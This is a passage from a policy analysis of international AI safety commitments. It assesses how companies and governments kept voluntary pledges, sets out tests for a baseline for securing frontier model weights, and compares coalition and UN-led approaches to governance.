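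Publishing a framework is also different from writing a good one. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A young industry was bound to look bad by the standards of nuclear power, as they acknowledge. Their figure of 54% is more useful, because a company could reach it by copying the best practice that any competitor had already adopted on each criterion. (SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The study discloses this.)

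The frameworks were particularly weak on thresholds, although these were central to what the companies had promised. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Most also made no firm commitment on large decisions such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider".

A company can also ignore its framework or change it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (also called a system card), although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyber abilities in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the next month, no longer contained those thresholds. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023,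 five of them from 2026. Some revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but it means outsiders have to check which version applied when a company released a model.

The most serious revisions concern the promise to stop. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a dangerous limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. As with strong security, a company that acts alone may fall behind its rivals. But these companies had competitors in 2024 too, and the Seoul text makes no exception for competition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats the findings as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

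The institute's overall grades, which range from a C+ for Anthropic to an F for Mistral, partly reflect its own policy preferences. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which no company was likely to do. The changes to the pause pledges are better evidence than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

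Five of the companies on the Dutch list for the Paris Call had also signed in Seoul: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. All except Mistral published a framework on time. That is a decent record of keeping promises to publish, and the Paris Call's disclosure clause is such a promise. It is much weaker evidence that the companies would shut down a profitable model.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

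The best-known complaint about the Seoul commitments concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Google published a six-page card about three weeks later and a longer report in late June. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not answered when asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model. Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate.

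In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its promises. According to the copy published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), they relied on paragraph VIII of the commitments, which covers outsiders' role in assessing risk. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name every outside tester and the dates of testing.

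Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. In a statement quoted by Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, it said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". But the company had told Time magazine that it gave U.K. AISI the model only after releasing it. The reply was therefore accurate but left out the timing, which matters a lot if testing is meant to find dangers before the public gets access.

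Google has a technical defence for the late model card, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model and Google had labelled the March release a preview. That is a poor excuse for a model that anyone could use, but it is hard to call the delay a clear breach. Google's position on outside testing is weaker. It had promised to explain how outsiders were involved, but five months after the release the parliamentarians were still complaining that it would not confirm whether the British institute had taken part.

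Other signatories' safety reporting had similar gaps. Nolan reports that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model. A company has much more freedom if it can decide which of its models a promise covers.

Google does not seem to have suffered any penalty beyond bad publicity. The parliamentarians wrote as individuals, together with a campaign group, not on behalf of the British government, which had co-hosted the summit where Google made the promise.

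### Scoring the White House commitments

Researchers have checked an earlier set of company promises more systematically. Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each.

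For model weights, for example, they looked for cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement came from promises whose wording can reasonably be interpreted in different ways, such as one to "empower" trust and safety teams.

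The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Anthropic was the only company to mention an insider risk programme. (The paper also gives the model-weight average as 22.9%, but with eleven companies at zero and none above two thirds, it cannot exceed 21%.)

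The 17% score reflects what companies disclosed about protecting their weights, not how well they protected them. Most security teams avoid describing their defences in public, and a developer with excellent protection would score zero if it published nothing about it. Some of the companies at zero, such as Palantir, mostly build on models made by others, while Meta was giving its main models away. The figures also predate the protections that Anthropic announced in May 2025. Still, each of the three indicators was met publicly by at least one company, so Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the others could disclose more without helping a thief.

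The same method can make companies look better than they are. Companies averaged 92%, their highest score, for labelling AI-generated audio and images so that people can trace where they came from, but several earned full marks because they made no audio or image models. All 16 also earned a point for belonging to a forum for sharing information, because they were members of a US government consortium. The agency that runs the consortium had published no record of its meetings, goals or achievements when it relaunched the group under a new name, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Wang and colleagues tried to allow for this by not counting membership alone as evidence that a company had shared information about risks.

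These assessments rely on companies' own documents and also exclude press reports and leaks, so a company that publishes a good policy and then breaks it could keep the point it earned for that policy. Only an auditor with access to the company could tell whether its conduct matches its documents, and neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments provide for one.

Percentages from different studies are not comparable either. OpenAI scored 83% in the study by Wang and colleagues and 33% in the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues, while Microsoft scored 73% and 18%. The gaps come mostly from different scoring criteria. Wang and colleagues gave a point for a minimum step that a company could defend in public, whereas the SaferAI study compared written plans with the practice of much older industries.

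### Scoring governments at the G7 and G20

The longest series of compliance scores for governments comes from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. Its researchers select some of the promises from each summit and examine what every member did about them before the next summit. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) tracks 20 promises from 18 June 2025 to 1 June 2026.

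The G7 Research Group gives each member +1 for full compliance with a promise, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. It then averages the scores and converts the result to a percentage, with an average of 0 becoming 50%. In its *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025), for example, seven members (counting the EU) got +1 for a promise about AI at work and France got 0, for an average of 0.88, or 94%.

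G7 members have mostly kept the AI promises that have been assessed, but few have been assessed, and several of those were very easy to keep. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports average compliance of 92% on AI since 2018, compared with 78% for all subjects in the G7's history. He concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. The AI average covers only four of the 127 promises that G7 leaders had made on AI and quantum technology by 2025.

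| Summit | What leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| G7, 2018 | To promote workforce development and reskilling | 75% |
| G7, 2019 | To "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" | 100% |
| G7, 2021 | To "aim to rally all partners" around an open, human-centred approach | 94% |
| G7, 2024 | To work to ensure that AI fosters inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| G20, 2023 | To promote cooperation and "further discussions" on governing AI | 100% |

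The promise that most clearly called for domestic programmes has the lowest score. The G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) scores the 2019 promise at 100%, but a government could keep that promise by sending officials to a few meetings. Members could keep the G20 promise the same way, and it is hard to see how one could have failed. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gives all 20 members full marks for it, including Russia and China.

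The advantage for AI disappears in a larger sample. Scott's *G7 France* reports an average score of 74% for 22 assessed promises on digital subjects, slightly below the G7's overall figure. Members' scores ranged from 90% for Britain to 51% for Italy. None of the promises in the table concerns the security of frontier models, so even a perfect score would not show that a government had considered how developers guard their models' weights.

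The G7's Hiroshima process gives a slightly better test, because companies can report on how they follow its code of conduct and the OECD publishes what they submit. G7 governments had created the process they promised, but three of the six G7-based companies that the Future of Life Institute graded (Meta, xAI and Mistral) had not submitted reports. The other three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had done so.

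### Whether the promises changed anything

A signatory can keep a promise by doing only what it would have done anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks when they promised to do so. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI published its own that December, and Google DeepMind followed a few days before the Seoul summit.

Among the other large developers, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their frameworks in early February 2025, in the days around the deadline. Some of them might have written one eventually, but the timing is difficult to explain without the deadline. This is probably the best available evidence that an AI summit changed what signatories did, although the change was only that they published a document.

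Scores can also be high because of who chose to sign. In the White House study, the companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed that September. Both groups signed more than 15 months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect the earlier signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, a coalition that attracts careful companies will look effective even without influencing them.

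Signing the Seoul commitments did not guarantee better practice. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, which never signed, scored 0.87 out of 4.3, while two signatories, xAI and Mistral, scored 0.65 and 0.33. DeepSeek, which also didn't sign, scored between xAI and Mistral. The five highest scores all went to signatories, but nine companies are too few to draw a firm conclusion from comparing signatories with non-signatories.

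From 2026 on, it is harder to tell whether a company has improved its framework because of its promises at Seoul or because of the law. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for large developers that violate their own published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute noted that five of the companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The voluntary frameworks may also have influenced the law, since companies had been publishing them for two years before California required them. If so, giving legislators a model may have mattered more than voluntary compliance did.

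To make future promises easier to assess, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company report, six months after signing, what it has done about every commitment and whether it would have done the same without signing. Companies would be tempted to exaggerate how much signing had changed what they did, but they would at least have to name specific actions that others could check. On this schedule, the developers that signed the Paris Call would report by May 2027, though they have not promised to do so.

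## Whether a coalition can set a baseline for securing frontier AI

Wang and colleagues had to turn the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions before they could score companies on them. Nobody has written such questions about how well a group of countries guards its frontier models. The State Department nonetheless announced, in the note that Tulsa Today reprinted, that the San Francisco signatories have "a common baseline", but whether they do depends on what a baseline has to contain.

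### Five tests

A baseline needs measures specific enough that two engineers who inspected the same site would agree on whether it complied, such as "No device that holds weights can send out more than one megabyte per second." An aim like "Protect the weights" is too general for that.

A baseline also needs a threshold for who is covered. Without one, the rules must be light enough for a hospital that runs a small program to read X-rays, and rules that light won't stop a foreign intelligence service. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, sets thresholds by type and quantity of material. A shipment containing two kilograms or more of plutonium falls into the strictest category, so escorts must watch it constantly and stay in contact with a response force. For AI, the threshold could be the computing power used in training or a dangerous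 ability that evaluators find in tests.

Someone must be able to check compliance, and the nuclear convention is weak on this point because it has no inspectors. To prevent theft, the baseline must also cover the organizations that hold the most dangerous model weights and the governments with authority over them.

The remaining test is whether a developer that falls short faces a consequence, such as losing a licence, a contract or its supply of chips. The US Defense Department's security rules for contractors do well on both this test and the one about checking compliance, as the MORSECORP settlement showed.

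A non-binding text could pass all five tests. Governments could use a declaration to agree on the measures, the threshold and a team of assessors, and each could then impose penalties under its own law. The table applies the tests to the two declarations of November 2026 and to the security agencies' guidelines of 2023.

| Test | San Francisco Declaration | Paris Call | 2023 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
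| Specific measures | No. Two broad categories of things to protect | In part. Shutdown mechanisms and disclosure, but no protection for weights | In part. Many concrete practices, but no required strength |
| Threshold for who is covered | No. Anything "essential to SI supply chains" | No. "Frontier models", without a definition | No. Every AI system |
| Way to check | No | In part. Published findings, and outside evaluation "where appropriate" | No. Providers judge themselves |
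| Coverage of the actors that matter | In part. The United States and several chip suppliers, but no developers, Taiwan or China | In part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China | In part. Agencies from 18 countries, including the United States, but not China |
| Consequence for failure | No | No | No |

None of the three passes any test outright, so the San Francisco signatories do not yet have a baseline.

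Even if a coalition combined the measures in the guidelines with the participation of the developers from Paris and the American government from San Francisco, it would still lack a threshold for who must comply and a consequence for not complying. These are probably the hardest parts to negotiate, because they determine which companies have to pay for better security and what happens to those that refuse.

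### A worked example of coverage

A simple calculation suggests that coverage is not the least urgent test, even though a coalition can add members later. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the calculation assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that a theft at one site does not change the likelihood of a theft at another.

Suppose twelve sites hold equally dangerous models. Ten are fairly well guarded, and each faces a 5% chance of theft in a given year. The other two are poorly guarded, and each faces a 20% chance. The chance that a year passes without any theft is 0.95 to the power of ten, multiplied by 0.80 squared, or about 38%. The chance of at least one theft is therefore about 62%.

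Now suppose that some of the sites adopt measures that cut their yearly risk to 1%.

| Sites that adopt the measures | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| The ten better-guarded sites | 42% |
| The two poorly guarded sites | 41% |
| All twelve | 11% |

Upgrading the two weak sites achieves slightly more than upgrading the ten strong ones. Even if the ten made their models impossible to steal, the chance of a theft somewhere would still be 36%. If one of the twelve developers published its weights for anyone to download, the others' security would no longer prevent thieves from getting that kind of model.

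Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in December that Europe's cyber security is only as strong as its weakest link, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. In the example, however, the ten careful sites remove about a third of the risk on their own. A coalition without full coverage is therefore still worth having, but it should spend much of its effort on the sites outside it.

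Real risks would not be independent. Several sites may run the same software, so one flaw could expose them all. Thefts would then cluster, making a year with no thefts more likely but a bad year much worse. Thieves also choose their targets. If better security at the ten sites pushed thieves towards the other two and raised the risk at each from 20% to 30%, the chance of at least one theft would be about 56%, and the coalition would have gained very little.

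Even in the best row of the table, the 11% yearly chance of theft adds up to about 45% over five years, although a model stolen in the fifth year might by then be less dangerous than the models everyone else is using.

### When a few states are enough

The twelve sites could be in fewer than twelve countries. If they were all in one country, its government could set the baseline without a declaration. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so the real situation is closer to this than the length of most signatory lists suggests. More than 170 governments could stay out of an agreement on guarding model weights without weakening it much, as long as no frontier developer keeps a copy of its model in their territory.

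UN secretary-general António Guterres similarly said in September 2026 that the countries with the highest capacity at the frontier should make contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. He leads an organization with 193 members and might have been expected to insist on including all of them from the start.

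A small group works less well for other kinds of AI security. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said that developers may build models in a few places but the risks can travel anywhere, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. He cited a World Bank report that counts 500 incident response teams, which deal with break-ins and outages, in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. If someone uses a stolen model to attack a bank in a country without such a team, a baseline for developers has already failed, and the country needs help responding.

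There are also few chip suppliers. The Standard notes that Japan supplies equipment and materials for chipmaking and that South Korea dominates advanced memory. Both signed in San Francisco. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines used to produce them, were not among the ten. Together, these governments could require anyone buying chips in large numbers to meet a stated security level.

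Nuclear suppliers did something like this after India's nuclear test in 1974. Seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, began to meet in London, and by 1978 a group of fifteen had published guidelines that made physical protection a condition of nuclear exports. The group could set the wording without the buyers' agreement, but it needed the rival superpower to take part, because buyers could otherwise have gone to Moscow for easier terms. Buyers could likewise avoid the terms of a chip coalition without China wherever Chinese chips are good enough.

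An export condition would also not cover American developers, the companies that matter most, because they can buy American chips at home without an export licence. The US government would have to impose the security level on them separately.

American developers signed the Paris Call, but their government has so far signed only the San Francisco Declaration. The Dutch government's list shows only Japan and Britain as having signed both, and Japan says it did not sign in Paris. Gill said 17 states backed the Paris Call by late November, so the overlap may have grown, but he did not name them.

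### Depth and the number of members

High compliance with an agreement may only mean that it required little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, responding to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their agreements without enforcement. Those scholars blamed most breaches on unclear wording, weak administration or unexpected events, and recommended help and transparency rather than punishment.

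Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but rejected the advice. They imagined a school board member comparing orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music, from Mahler to Haydn. States similarly tend to choose agreements they can keep. Downs and colleagues therefore measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

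A model of two countries with tariffs of 100% shows why deep agreements require enforcement. Each country gains if both cut their tariffs, but it gains more if it cheats while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The only deterrent is the threat of a temporary return to high tariffs, and a deeper cut requires a longer punishment. In the model, two periods of punishment are enough to support a cut of 5%, but even a threat never to cooperate again supports a cut of only about 37%.

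The record on AI fits this model quite well. Developers mostly published the frameworks they had promised, which required little of them, and several weakened their pledges to pause. The model also suggests that a coalition could set a baseline at SL2 on RAND's scale without penalties and with little enforcement, because the leading developers have probably passed that level already. Meeting SL4 would slow a developer's research, and one that quietly skipped parts of it would gain on its competitors. A promise to reach SL4 would need a penalty large enough to cancel that gain.

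People often cite this work for the claim that wide agreements tend to be shallow. The 1996 article is about depth and enforcement, but the same three scholars addressed the question of membership two years later in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. They argued that a group can reach deeper cooperation by starting with the most willing states and admitting others later than by including every state from the beginning, because reluctant states would weaken the original terms. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a coalition.

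The Indian organizers delayed the New Delhi declaration by a day to collect more signatures, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), and ended up with a text that nearly anyone could endorse. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the American signature showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". A very broad text can also lose the support of governments that want it to go further. Britain refused to sign the 2025 Paris summit statement partly because it did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to a spokesperson quoted by CSIS.

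However, small groups have written shallow texts too. The ten governments that signed in San Francisco asked less of anyone than the 27 countries did in the Seoul ministers' statement. The argument for starting small depends on the founders wanting more than everyone else. The San Francisco founders mainly wanted safer supply chains, and there is little sign that they wanted strict rules for guarding weights.

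### Whether soft law hardens

A weak text could still be the first step towards a strong one. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes hard law as precise, legally binding rules that a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and apply. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. States often prefer it because it is easier to negotiate, takes less of their autonomy, and lets them learn from it before committing themselves. The chance to learn first matters for frontier AI because specialists still disagree about what would stop a major state from stealing a model.

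Rules for protecting nuclear material began as recommendations and later became binding. The International Atomic Energy Agency published the recommendations in 1972. States turned much of the content into a binding convention in 1980, but it mostly covered material in international transport. In 2005 they agreed to extend the duties to material used or stored within their own borders, and that amendment took effect in 2016. The precedent is encouraging in one way, because the aim, as with securing frontier AI, was to stop thieves from taking something dangerous. But binding rules for domestic sites took effect 44 years after the first recommendations.

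The route from soft text to binding law also depends on how specific the soft text is. Experts had written down categories and protective measures for nuclear material before diplomats began work on the convention. Britain's code for smart devices was similarly specific before three of its guidelines became law. The San Francisco Declaration is imprecise as well as non-binding, so it contains hardly anything a future legislator could make binding. The 2023 guidelines and the European standard that grew out of them are much better candidates, even though no head of government signed them.

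Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, called the New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to build binding commitments on top of them, according to Free Malaysia Today. He may be too generous about that text, but campaigners can quote a voluntary promise when they ask for a law.

Soft law can also work against hard law. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes the two as "antagonists" in some cases, while in others they complement or replace each other. Powerful states that disagree about who should bear the burden may use a new non-binding text to undermine a binding rule they dislike. The Europeans feared roughly this when the Americans proposed a working group on regulation. If that group recommends lighter rules than the EU's AI Act, companies will have an international text to cite against the Act.

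### Whether a norm could spread

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink offered a more hopeful account in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They argued that committed campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. Once enough governments have adopted it, often about a third of all states, others follow quickly because they want to look respectable. Eventually governments take the norm for granted. In one of their main examples, about 60 governments supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and around 120 signed the treaty that December.

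A third of the UN's members is about 64 countries. The Call for Control had half that many in late November, when Gill counted 32 states, up from 20 at its launch two months earlier. The Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration are much further from 64. The New Delhi declaration passed that number at its release in February, when 86 countries backed it, but it contains no security rule that a government could break, so it is unclear what norm would have spread.

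Finnemore and Sikkink added that some states count for more than others. A norm needs the support of the states without which it would fail in practice, and for guarding frontier weights these are the United States and China. Sixty more signatures from countries without a frontier developer would do little to prevent theft. The landmine ban spread without the United States or China and still helped, because each country that gave up mines made some people safer. Partial participation helps less with frontier models because, as the worked example shows, one badly guarded copy can undo much of the work done to guard the others.

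Secrecy is another obstacle. Governments destroyed stockpiles of mines in front of cameras, where their neighbours could see it. Developers hide the details of their security for good reasons, so a government can't easily tell whether others are following the norm and is less likely to feel embarrassed about falling behind. A narrower norm might spread more easily. Developers could name their security level and let an outside auditor confirm it without making their defences public. If most large customers expected this, a developer that refused would stand out.

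### Dependence on the United States

Supporters of Pax Silica can reasonably argue that a coalition is the quickest way to get enforceable commitments. Pax Silica's members already discuss the chips and data centres that a baseline would rely on, and they can exclude a partner that ignores the rules. They don't have to wait for China's approval, and they can admit new members on fixed terms, as the founders did with their first declaration.

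European and Chinese critics have both made versions of the argument that the group's strongest member would gain most of the control. They say partners that promise to rely less on untrusted suppliers, which mostly means Chinese ones, have to buy more from American companies. The US government can then change the terms, as it did for Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026.

This dependence predates the coalition, however. In November 2025, a few weeks before Pax Silica began, two directors of the Paris Peace Forum signed a call for mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together, based on a note by Yoshua Bengio and others. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), they warned that countries without frontier models or the hardware to train them would have to choose between "dependence and weakness".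 On this view, a government without a frontier model remains dependent even if it refuses to join Pax Silica, and it may have less influence over the countries that have one.

Enforcing a baseline is a harder problem, because someone must be able to withhold something from those who don't meet it. In AI, that is mostly the United States, through chips and access to models. Critics of Pax Silica object to this same leverage, but if a coalition removed all of it, reputation would be its only penalty.

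The members could still limit how Washington uses that leverage. They could publish the criteria for cutting off a partner, which is close to what the Europeans asked for before San Francisco. They could also use assessors from several countries and hold American developers to the same security level. The partners have some leverage too, because American companies need Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking materials and Australian minerals. None of these governments could easily resist Washington alone, but together they could probably insist on being consulted. The bilateral agreements make this harder, because each partner negotiates without the others.

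Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants contracts for AI systems to give her government a way to switch off what it has bought, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. She would also make an AI developer pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. A small country has little chance of getting such terms alone, which is one reason she prefers to negotiate through the United Nations.

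### Calls for a global agreement

Mottley and Guterres hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, eight days after the San Francisco signing. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported that Guterres asked member states there to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" with independent oversight for managing AI risks. He suggested countries start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*.

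Gill described the framework as a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. In his speech, Guterres said he did not assume one model would suit every country. He wanted comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The framework would therefore let each government decide how strict to be, at least at first.

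The strongest argument for including everyone is that the people at risk deserve a say. Mottley complained that small states often have no voice in rules that affect them. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's July dialogue had never taken part in a discussion of AI governance. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017. A country that helped write the rules also has more reason to report an incident or stop a weakly guarded data centre from opening in its territory.

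The obvious difficulty is getting the United States and China to agree. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either had promised anything in Bridgetown. Trump had called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" in September, according to Business Standard, and his delegation in New Delhi had rejected global governance. China speaks more favorably of the United Nations, but it has also founded its own organization. If both refuse, a UN framework with 190 members could still leave out nearly all the frontier developers.

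Funding and leadership are also uncertain. Guterres has proposed a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the hosts' closing statement named no donors. His term ends in December, and he can only advise his successor to continue the work. A one-year deadline is therefore ambitious, even for a non-binding document.

Some European ministers want something firmer. On 1 December, as EU digital ministers met in Brussels, Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said that the Union should speak with one voice and initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, wanted Europe to have an important role in shaping the framework and, Newsbomb reported, rejected the idea that AI safety was only other regions' business. Estonia's minister asked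 for something more modest, a global understanding of risks such as autonomous weapons.

Tanács has explained his proposal in the most detail. According to 444.hu's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), he told Hungarian journalists that governments had to move beyond studies and ministerial statements, and that companies' voluntary pledges were not enough. Hungary proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would assess a model's risks while developers were still building and testing it, and who could slow or stop the work if they judged the model too dangerous.

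That proposal has stronger compliance checks and consequences for violations than anything leaders signed in November, but its coverage is weaker because Europe has few frontier developers of its own. The EU can set conditions for companies that sell in its market, but an American developer could respond by keeping its most advanced models out of Europe.

Some developers want governments to take over part of the work of securing frontier AI. According to WGAU (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at the G7 summit in June that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails and that safety should not be left to technology companies. A company can sincerely want governments involved and also hope for rules that suit it, so his support doesn't show which rules would be best.

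A coalition and a global framework could divide the work. The few governments with frontier developers or chip suppliers could agree on a security level and enforce it, while the UN network helped everyone else test models, report incidents and recover from attacks. This would answer part of Mottley's complaint only if the smaller group published its rules and let others comment on them. Someone would also have to put theft on the agenda, because the safety tests, incident reports and transparency that Guterres asked for in Bridgetown would not by themselves stop anyone from copying a model's weights.
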